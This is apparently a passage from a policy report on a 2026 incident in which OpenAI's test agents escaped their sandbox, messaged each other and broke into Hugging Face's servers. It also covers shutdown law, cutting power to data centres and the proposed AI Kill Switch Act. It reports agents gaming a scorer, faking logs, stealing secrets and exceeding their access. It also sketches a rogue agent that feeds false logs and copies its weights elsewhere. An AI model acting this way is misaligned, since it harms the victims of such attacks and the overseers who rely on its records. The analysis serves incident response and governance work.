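The June order against Claude had shown that officials can get a model switched off within hours once they know which model they are worried about, but in July they didn't know whom to give an order to. Most of the delay was the time OpenAI took to detect and diagnose the problem. Its staff had seen warning signs in May.

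### Sixty-eight days from the first message to the alert

OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes, isolated computers with little or no access to the internet. Agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted itself, and they misused it in two ways. They left messages there for one another, although OpenAI intended them to work alone, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives most of the dates:

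- 12 May: an agent left the first message, asking other agents for a missing file.
- Late May: agents reached the internet through Artifactory. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- 5 July: after the agents' activity had crashed Artifactory, OpenAI opened a security incident, found that someone had gained administrator access, and took the server offline.
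- 7 July: the hacking tests resumed.
- 8 July: agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.
- 11 July: agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers.
- 13 July: Hugging Face cut them off, according to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.
- 19 July: another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face's break-in.
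- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI's decisive alert therefore came 68 days after the first message and eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face. Counting from the first message is a little unfair to OpenAI, because that message only asked for a file and the agents could post on the board with a password OpenAI had given them. But by 27 June the staff on call had worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. If OpenAI had stopped the tests at any time in the next two weeks and kept them stopped, the agents would probably not have got into Hugging Face.

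The best independent figures come from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agent still went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

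The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI also limited their work to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI has therefore provided the only detailed account of why the earlier warnings failed.

### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

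OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the company handled early signs of misbehaviour badly. One team had seen the message board in May, and on-call staff identified it eight days before the 5 July response, but the leaders of that response did not know about it or understand why it mattered. OpenAI has not explained how far up the company the May sighting was reported, and says it is still reviewing the matter.

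Responders on 5 July treated the agents' activity as a break-in. They found an unauthorised user account and scripts that could run commands, as a human hacker might leave behind. They removed the shared password, blocked the vulnerable functions and rebuilt the server. This wiped the agents' message board but did not address their reason for using one. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When the tests resumed, agents again had tasks they could not solve honestly, and they reached the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

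This was the mistake Gruetzemacher warns about, relaxing containment before removing the threat. The incident also doesn't fit neatly into his division between accidents and hostile systems. The agents weren't hostile to OpenAI, but when it closed one route, they found another, as an opponent would.

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. One likely explanation is that hacking tests produce activity that looks like hacking, so alerts from them are easy to dismiss. The company says that misbehaving agents don't fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents. It is now writing rules on which behaviour requires escalation and who may stop a test.

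Automatic monitoring would have helped, though perhaps less than OpenAI suggests. Before the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many models for signs of misconduct, but not in these tests. It says its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI has improved its monitors with hindsight, so detecting this incident is an easy test for them. Security staff also let the test continue after receiving an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

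OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The alarm on 27 June was real, so responders would have been expected to pause the activity, but only if somebody had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

### How the two companies ended it

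Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's AI-assisted monitoring first detected the attack. The company fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced stolen passwords and keys. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

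Hugging Face wanted to use a frontier model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions for its investigation, but commercial providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it says such work usually takes. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access to its models for security work. Government investigators could also have their requests blocked unless they arrange similar access in advance.

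Hugging Face may have been only partly responsible for ending the attack. Many of the agents' test runs ended early on 12 July, the day before the company cut the agents off, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Other agents were still downloading the company's private source code early on the 13th, so cutting them off probably prevented further theft.

It then took the companies a week to realise they were investigating the same incident. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The two did not compare evidence until 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords, and its own investigation included the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

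Those three days mattered because agents were still loose in OpenAI's network. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, took full control of a machine in a research cluster and created an administrator account. If the companies had compared evidence on the 17th, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before any of this happened.

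Stopping every copy of the main model took longer still. OpenAI blocked the hacking test completely on 20 July and reported by 23 July that everything using that family of models had shut down. It found and shut down another version on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to shut down models on its own computers, but it had no company-wide tool for finding and halting tests of a given kind, and is now building one. A government order on 19 July would have depended on the same staff and tools, so it probably would not have stopped the models much faster.

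### What governments did

No government seems to have helped contain the attack. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement by the time it went public on 16 July, but it had cut off the agents three days earlier and could not say who had sent them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's technical report names several outside helpers, including CrowdStrike, but mentions no public agency. Neither company's account describes any action by the White House.

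Officials may have given some help that remains confidential, but it could hardly have affected how Hugging Face contained the break-in. A shutdown power like the one in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would also have been useless before 20 July, because nobody could have told officials which company should receive the order.

An agency that received reports from both companies might have connected the two incidents sooner. OpenAI had evidence of a compromised Artifactory server by 5 July, and Hugging Face's investigation later found that server's address. If both companies had filed technical details, the agency could have matched them around 16 July, too late to help Hugging Face but three days before the worst of the damage inside OpenAI.

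Officials became more active after OpenAI's public statement:

| Date in 2026 | Official action | Days after OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | European Commission says it is in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic | 10 |
| 10 August | California state hearing | 20 |
| 26 August | report of Commission requests for information to more than 30 AI companies | 36 |
| 14 October | report of Commission requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | 85 |
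| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 |
| 6 December | Commission still assessing the companies' replies | 138 |

The Commission's talks also concerned Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organisations during testing. Foo reported the talks in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, two days before the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. An anonymous article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official who said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. OpenAI can have done so only about a day before, since it made the connection on 20 July and announced it on the 21st.

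*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) called the August requests the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission still wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisation in the EU. Stanciuc adds that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, and that a company that broke the rules could pay up to 3% of its yearly sales.

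California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI but had little success, according to Mission Local.

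Five months is not unusual for an investigation of a large company, and there was less reason to hurry once the agents had stopped. The dates are therefore weak evidence of how fast governments could contain an incident, but better evidence of how little officials could find out for themselves. OpenAI's July statement (OpenAI, 2026) described the break-in but left out the warnings of May and June, and the company decided how much outside investigators could see.

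| Stage | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | within about two days of the break-in | first sighting in late May, decisive alert on 19 July | told by the companies, after Hugging Face had ended the attack |
| Diagnosis | AI agents identified by 16 July, their owner on 20 July | connection made on 20 July | depended on the companies' accounts |
| Decision | to cut off the agents, by 13 July | to let the test run on 27 June, to stop it on 19 July | no known decision on containment |
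| Legal authority | none needed | none needed | EU enforcement powers from 2 August |
| Execution | access cut on 13 July | 5.5 hours to begin stopping the tests, 10 days to the last known version | no known part in containment |
| Verification | outside forensic specialists | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research | EU assessing the companies' replies in December |

### Why California's reporting law did not apply

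California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident". At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, set out the test he had to apply. The law has four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the known losses were small, so none of those applied. The fourth kind requires no injury or damage, but it has three conditions:

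1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It does this outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
3. The incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The August reports make the first condition much easier to meet. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked on ways to fake, edit or delete records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records they evaluated contained successful fakes, all on a small scale. OpenAI says the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and found little evidence that they wanted to deceive human reviewers. It also says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its monitors ultimately read. Still, the agents were trying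 to deceive a system that OpenAI used to check them. The emergency office had given its view 16 days before these reports appeared.

The law's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking against a set target, not to make agents fake their records or attack another company, so the second condition is probably met too.

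The third condition is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena think an incident with little damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties the law was written for. But a break-in can reveal a danger without causing much harm, and OpenAI called this one a "warning shot" showing that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. The office's conclusion is defensible, but the case for a mandatory report is stronger than it looked at the hearing.

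The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach involving an AI company. That limit makes sense when the company is the victim of a break-in, but less sense when its own models have attacked somebody else.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. However, Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being proved right.

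### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, so the same doubts about whether the break-in qualifies would arise in all three states. New York's reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, would apply only if the break-in qualified.

Even then, the deadline would matter less than the event that started the clock:

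| If the clock started on | 72-hour limit | 15-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, about when a team saw the message board | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June, when staff traced the first alert | 30 June | 12 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection | 23 July | 4 August |

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came before both deadlines in the last row. A reporting duty could have helped Hugging Face only if it had covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May or June, before any outside company was harmed. Arnold and Llerena argue for such a wider duty. But officials would also have had to recognise the danger from a short report, and OpenAI's own staff, who could examine the system itself, had decided that the test could continue.

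When companies have no duty to disclose incidents, the public depends on them to volunteer the information. OpenAI quickly disclosed the July break-in, but Mission Local says Reuters later linked the company to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover the May incident either.

The EU's AI Act separately requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, to track and report serious incidents (WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm guide, 2026). The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of passwords and private code might count as serious harm to property, but that would stretch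 the definition.

The Act also exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The Commission may have a better argument that the Act covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and was already on sale, though OpenAI was testing it with fewer safeguards than customers get.

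The Commission could avoid the question of what counts as a serious incident. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins might instead show a failure to assess risks during internal research, Stanciuc writes. The Act's duties for the most advanced models include addressing the risks of loss of control and cyber attack, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

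The Commission can get more information than a state emergency office receives. A report under the three state laws needs to include little more than the date and a short summary. The Commission can ask detailed questions and evaluate a model, and it can fine a company just for refusing to answer or giving misleading answers, a lawyer told The Next Web.

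## Cutting electricity to a data centre

The AI cases of June and July 2026 both ended when a company switched off its own models. If a company could not or would not do that, a government might try to cut the electricity to the data centre instead. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this fast enough.

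Backup generators are probably a bigger problem than the legal gap, because they could keep a data centre running for days even if the electricity company were lawfully ordered to cut its power.

### Six responses, from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Response | Who acts | What can go wrong |
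|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | developer, or the company using the model | the system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect the system from networks and cancel its passwords | developer, cloud provider | the system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | developer | copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
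| 4. Shut down the building | data-centre operator | the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the building | internet carriers, exchange points, the building's operator | one missed connection could defeat the effort, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the building from the grid | electricity company, grid operator, government | backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

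AI companies are working on the early responses. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These could save the hours its staff needed in July to begin stopping the tests. But Axios also notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not shut them down.

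Officials would consider cutting the power only if the other responses had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons they might fail: the developer doesn't want to act, the developer can't act, the system has turned the developer's own passwords and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. In an accident, all four are very unlikely to occur together, but a hostile system would try to cause them by deceiving or threatening the people who could stop it. People can also miss the danger without being deceived, as in June, when OpenAI's staff traced a real alert to the hacking test and let the test continue.

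### An agent in rented space

Colgan and colleagues use an invented case to illustrate the problem. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs the resulting agent at a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the model's developer no control over the agent or the machines it runs on.

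Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates so many new passwords for itself that nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The building's operator would then be best placed to act, because it knows which machines the firm uses and could switch off only those. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes this option, and warns that unplugging a whole data centre would harm anyone else who relied on it. In a shared building, that might include a bank or another hospital. But the operator might be sued for cutting off a paying customer whose logs looked normal, so it could well insist on a court order.

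In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the AI agent is dangerous enough to justify a power cut but does not threaten civilisation. They avoided a more extreme threat because officials facing one might quickly disregard the legal and organisational obstacles.

This is a good way to test the law, but the finding covers only what officials could do lawfully, and they may be able to do more in practice. On 11 September 2001 the FAA's operations manager acted first and got his superiors' support afterwards. An electricity company might be less willing to take that risk for the government. Vaccine makers in 1976 wanted legal protection before they would supply the swine flu programme, and a utility asked to cut off a customer might want the same.

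### Which building, and on whose authority?

The report identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail. For example, the agent could be hard to find, backup power could keep the data centre running, or it could be unclear how the law applies and which institution should act.

Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a rogue agent are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites that could have produced it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that finding a rogue system could be "effectively impossible", though it considers data centres fairly simple to shut down once someone has found the right ones. The Brown scenario mostly avoids this difficulty by assuming that officials can identify the hardware. After Hugging Face cut off the agents in July, it took a week to learn whose they were.

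Once officials have found the building, they need legal authority to cut its electricity. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that US electricity rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. The people who wrote the rules did not expect that events inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away.

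Electricity authorities have some emergency powers over data centres, but they are meant for shortages. During a heatwave in July 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, received approval to cut supply to data centres "as a last resort" (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*). The Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*), so they could comply fully and keep their computers running. Officials might try to stretch these powers to cover a rogue agent, much as the Commerce Department stretched export controls in June, but a grid operator with plenty of electricity would have reason to question the order.

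Colgan and colleagues therefore think that going to court is the realistic option if private companies won't act voluntarily. In an urgent case, a US judge can issue a temporary order the same day, sometimes without hearing the other side. But government lawyers would have to explain which machines they wanted to stop and why, and the agent's false logs would conflict with their explanation.

Colgan and colleagues also say that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. For instance, the kill-switch proposal that members of Congress made in July 2026 relies on the AI company to disable its own processes and does not involve a physical switch, according to the German broadcaster DW.

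### Data centres that lost the grid and kept running

When a data centre loses its electricity supply, a switch moves it to batteries in less than one cycle of the alternating current, or a sixtieth of a second in the United States. Generators then start, and the computers keep running throughout, according to Power Magazine.

Colgan and colleagues say that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events. Northern Virginia, the world's busiest data-centre market, has had at least four since 2024:

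- 10 July 2024: a surge protector failed on a power line, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts (MW) switched to backup power, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US research laboratory.
- February 2025: about 40 data centres switched to backup when a high-voltage line malfunctioned. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes, according to MishTalk's *A New Threat to the Grid, a Sudden Drop in Demand*.
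- Late June and early July 2025: a fire knocked out a substation, and the data centres it supplied ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb, in *Data Centers and Outages*.
- 22 July 2026: a mechanical failure took a line out of service at 7:56 a.m., according to PJM, and data centres across the area left the grid. Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, puts the loss at roughly 3,000 MW. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, gives 3,800 MW and reports that it was the largest such event in PJM's history.

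The substation fire is the closest parallel to a deliberate power cut because the substation could no longer supply the data centres it served. In July 2024 and July 2026, the data centres disconnected themselves in response to brief faults, although they could have stayed on the grid. After the fire, the data centres still ran for days, and a rogue agent on their machines could have kept running throughout.

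Disconnecting a data centre from the grid is least useful when the operator refuses to cooperate, which is when officials would most want to do it. To stop the computers, somebody would also have to shut off the batteries and generators. A cooperative operator could do that in minutes, but it could just as easily switch off the agent's machines and leave the grid connection alone. If the operator refused, police might have to enter the building, or officials might have to block fuel deliveries and wait for the fuel to run out.

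It would also be hard to tell whether the cut had worked, because the electricity meter would read zero even while the agent kept running on the site's own generators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests combining power readings with knowledge of a site's generators, or possibly using thermal imaging.

The execution times below are rough estimates for the Brown scenario, apart from the time on generators, which comes from the 2025 fire:

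| Stage | Operator cooperates | Operator refuses and officials cut the grid supply |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | after several weeks of break-ins | after several weeks of break-ins |
| Diagnosis | operator matches the agent to a customer's machines | officials trace the machines from outside |
| Decision | operator can decide alone | officials must agree that the agent is out of control |
| Legal authority | operator's contract with the customer, if it allows this | court order, the same day at best |
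| Execution | minutes | seconds to cut the supply, then up to several days on generators |
| Verification | staff check the machines | meter reads zero while the computers may still be running |

Cutting off one ordinary data centre would not endanger the grid. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that about 60 connection points dropped out in July 2024, the largest using 85 MW. The Texas grid operator estimates that its system could fail if it suddenly lost more than about 2,600 MW of demand, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026). PJM's grid is larger and survived a bigger loss in July 2026. But officials who didn't know which building held the agent might want to disconnect a whole region. They would then have to stagger the cuts to protect the grid, which would give the agent more time to leave.

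### If the agent restarts somewhere else

A power cut is unlikely to work if the agent can set itself up on other computers before officials detect it and issue an order. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. Their analysis covers only agents that can't move this way.

If the model's weights fill one terabyte and the data centre has a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying them elsewhere would take about 13 minutes. Finding suitable computers to run the copy could take longer, though an agent with stolen passwords and extorted money might be able to rent them. Even if that took two days, the agent would have moved before a data centre with three days of generator fuel lost power.

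It may therefore be better to cut the building's network connections first and its power afterwards. An isolated agent could keep running on generators, but it could no longer attack hospitals or copy itself elsewhere. Officials might have to reach many private companies to do this, and they could miss a connection. Still, a single building has fewer network connections than a whole region, and generators can't restore them once they are cut.

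### Last resorts against an agent that has spread

Cutting electricity to one data centre would achieve little if copies of the AI were already running on computers around the world. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that threatened humanity or the government's survival.

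The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, which creates electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, so data centres might survive an attack that wrecked the power grid. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better where officials know their targets.

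Another option is to shut down much of the internet, which officials could attempt in three ways:

- They could make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. This would require control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- They could disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more practical, because nine of the 12 organisations that run those servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
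- They could physically disconnect exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchanges and many private links, so some traffic would get through.

Any of these would badly disrupt banks, emergency services, factories and the armed forces. None would delete the AI, and the people trying to delete it would have to coordinate without the internet.

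The last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would copy themselves widely to use up the computing power it needed, while others would find its copies and delete them. The government could give its programs whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But a program with enough freedom to defeat a hostile AI might also be hard to control. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two options, but it remains highly speculative.

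Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not offer an effective solution, which makes prevention more important. This conclusion applies only to the extreme case, because the paper excludes local measures such as power cuts and anything that would require lengthy negotiations with other countries during the crisis. Vermeer argues that if governments arranged these measures beforehand, they could respond locally and quickly in many places at once, with less damage than a single global measure would cause.

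## Legal powers to order an AI system shut down

Telling a company to stop its own AI model would be much easier than cutting off a data centre's electricity, if officials had the power to give the order. By early December 2026 the United States had no law written to provide that power. In June the Commerce Department relied on export controls instead, but lawyers dispute whether those apply to a model that customers use over the internet. Congress and California are considering powers designed for AI, and the European Union and China already have some.

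The most detailed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown without going to court first, but it probably would not have allowed such an order in either of the two incidents its sponsors cite.

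### Which companies the Kill Switch Act covers

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. A company has to comply if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that contains one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
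- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue.

The revenue test could exempt the newest models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the test as counting only revenue from the particular system. If that's right, a model released in January would be exempt until the next January, however dangerous it was. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for three days when the government acted in June, so they would have been exempt. The bill would work better if the test counted a company's revenue from all its large models.

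CISA, the cybersecurity agency inside Homeland Security, could probably fix this, because the bill directs it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. That deadline is ambitious, since federal rules often take years. But the bill's own definitions would apply in the meantime, so Homeland Security apparently wouldn't have to wait for the rules before issuing an emergency order.

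The $500 million threshold also leaves out smaller companies running powerful systems. The mid-sized firm in the Brown University scenario, whose hacking agent gets out of control, would be too small for the Act to cover. The Act would cover the model's developer, but the developer has no control over the agent.

### What those companies would have to do

CISA would require each covered company to be able to stop its model from producing answers, cut off all its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. This may be the most useful part of the bill, because in July OpenAI took ten days to find and stop the last known version of the model behind the break-in, partly because it had no company-wide tool for halting tests.

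However, the bill doesn't require companies to practise a shutdown. It also exempts companies from penalties for technical defects they correct within 30 days of discovering them. A company could find out during an emergency that its off switch was broken, repair it three weeks later, and pay no fine.

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, the same as California's usual limit. Homeland Security could act sooner if it heard of the incident some other way, and it could demand documents and testimony.

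### From an incident to an order

An emergency order would work like this:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which can include a full shutdown.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and records, warns users as far as it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
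4. CISA checks this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if no answer comes, the request counts as refused. A company that used its full 48 hours might not get a reply until a week after the order. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no date on which an order expires.

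A company that defies an order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. For the smallest covered company, 25 days of the maximum fine would equal a year's revenue from the system. A company earning $50 billion a year would make $20 million in about three and a half hours. Homeland Security also has to offer the company a hearing before it imposes a fine, so fines could deter a refusal but wouldn't stop a model immediately. If a company refused, the Attorney General could sue, which would leave the decision to a judge.

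The Secretary can issue an order only if an incident "has occurred". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, described the power more broadly in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), saying the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only in its instructions to CISA on what to consider when writing rules for companies.

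This restriction is less serious than it sounds, because most covered incidents don't require any harm. They are:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

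Officials could therefore act early against a model that was deceiving its monitors, if they could find out about the deception. They would be in a worse position if a terrorist used an obedient model to design a weapon, because this would not count as an incident until 10 people had died or the damage had reached $100 million.

### Neither of the 2026 incidents fits

The bill probably addresses neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the jailbreak that led to the June order against Claude, although Lieu's office says it "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents".

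The break-in may not count as a covered incident, because those have to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported on the day Lieu introduced the bill that OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. The model that did most of the damage wasn't a covered system either, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI had never offered to customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale but too new to have earned anything the year before.

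Homeland Security could reasonably have argued that the testing exclusion didn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could have said that the agents were still working on their test when they broke in. Apart from this exclusion, the agents' behaviour closely matches what the bill describes, since they pursued a goal nobody had given them and some of them faked records of what they had done.

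CISA might not be able to close this gap by itself. Roll Call reports that the agency would decide which incidents the bill covers, but the sponsors' text of 13 July lets it update only the definitions of companies and systems. Congress could close the gap with one sentence ending the exclusion once a system acts on somebody else's computers without permission.

In the June case, Amazon researchers testing Fable had found a way to make it help with hacking. As far as the public knows, nobody had died, and the model had done what its users asked without hiding anything or resisting a shutdown. Homeland Security could not have issued an order on those facts, so the government would still have needed the export law that Lieu's office says it "awkwardly" used.

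The bill's prospects are uncertain. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu urged Congress in August to pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), and he repeated this in November. House Democrats have since elected him to their fourth-highest post, which should help. But this Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to start again.

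### California's plan

On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four experts. The recommendations would give California the authority to "order an immediate shutdown in an emergency" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would have to develop shutdown procedures and have them verified.

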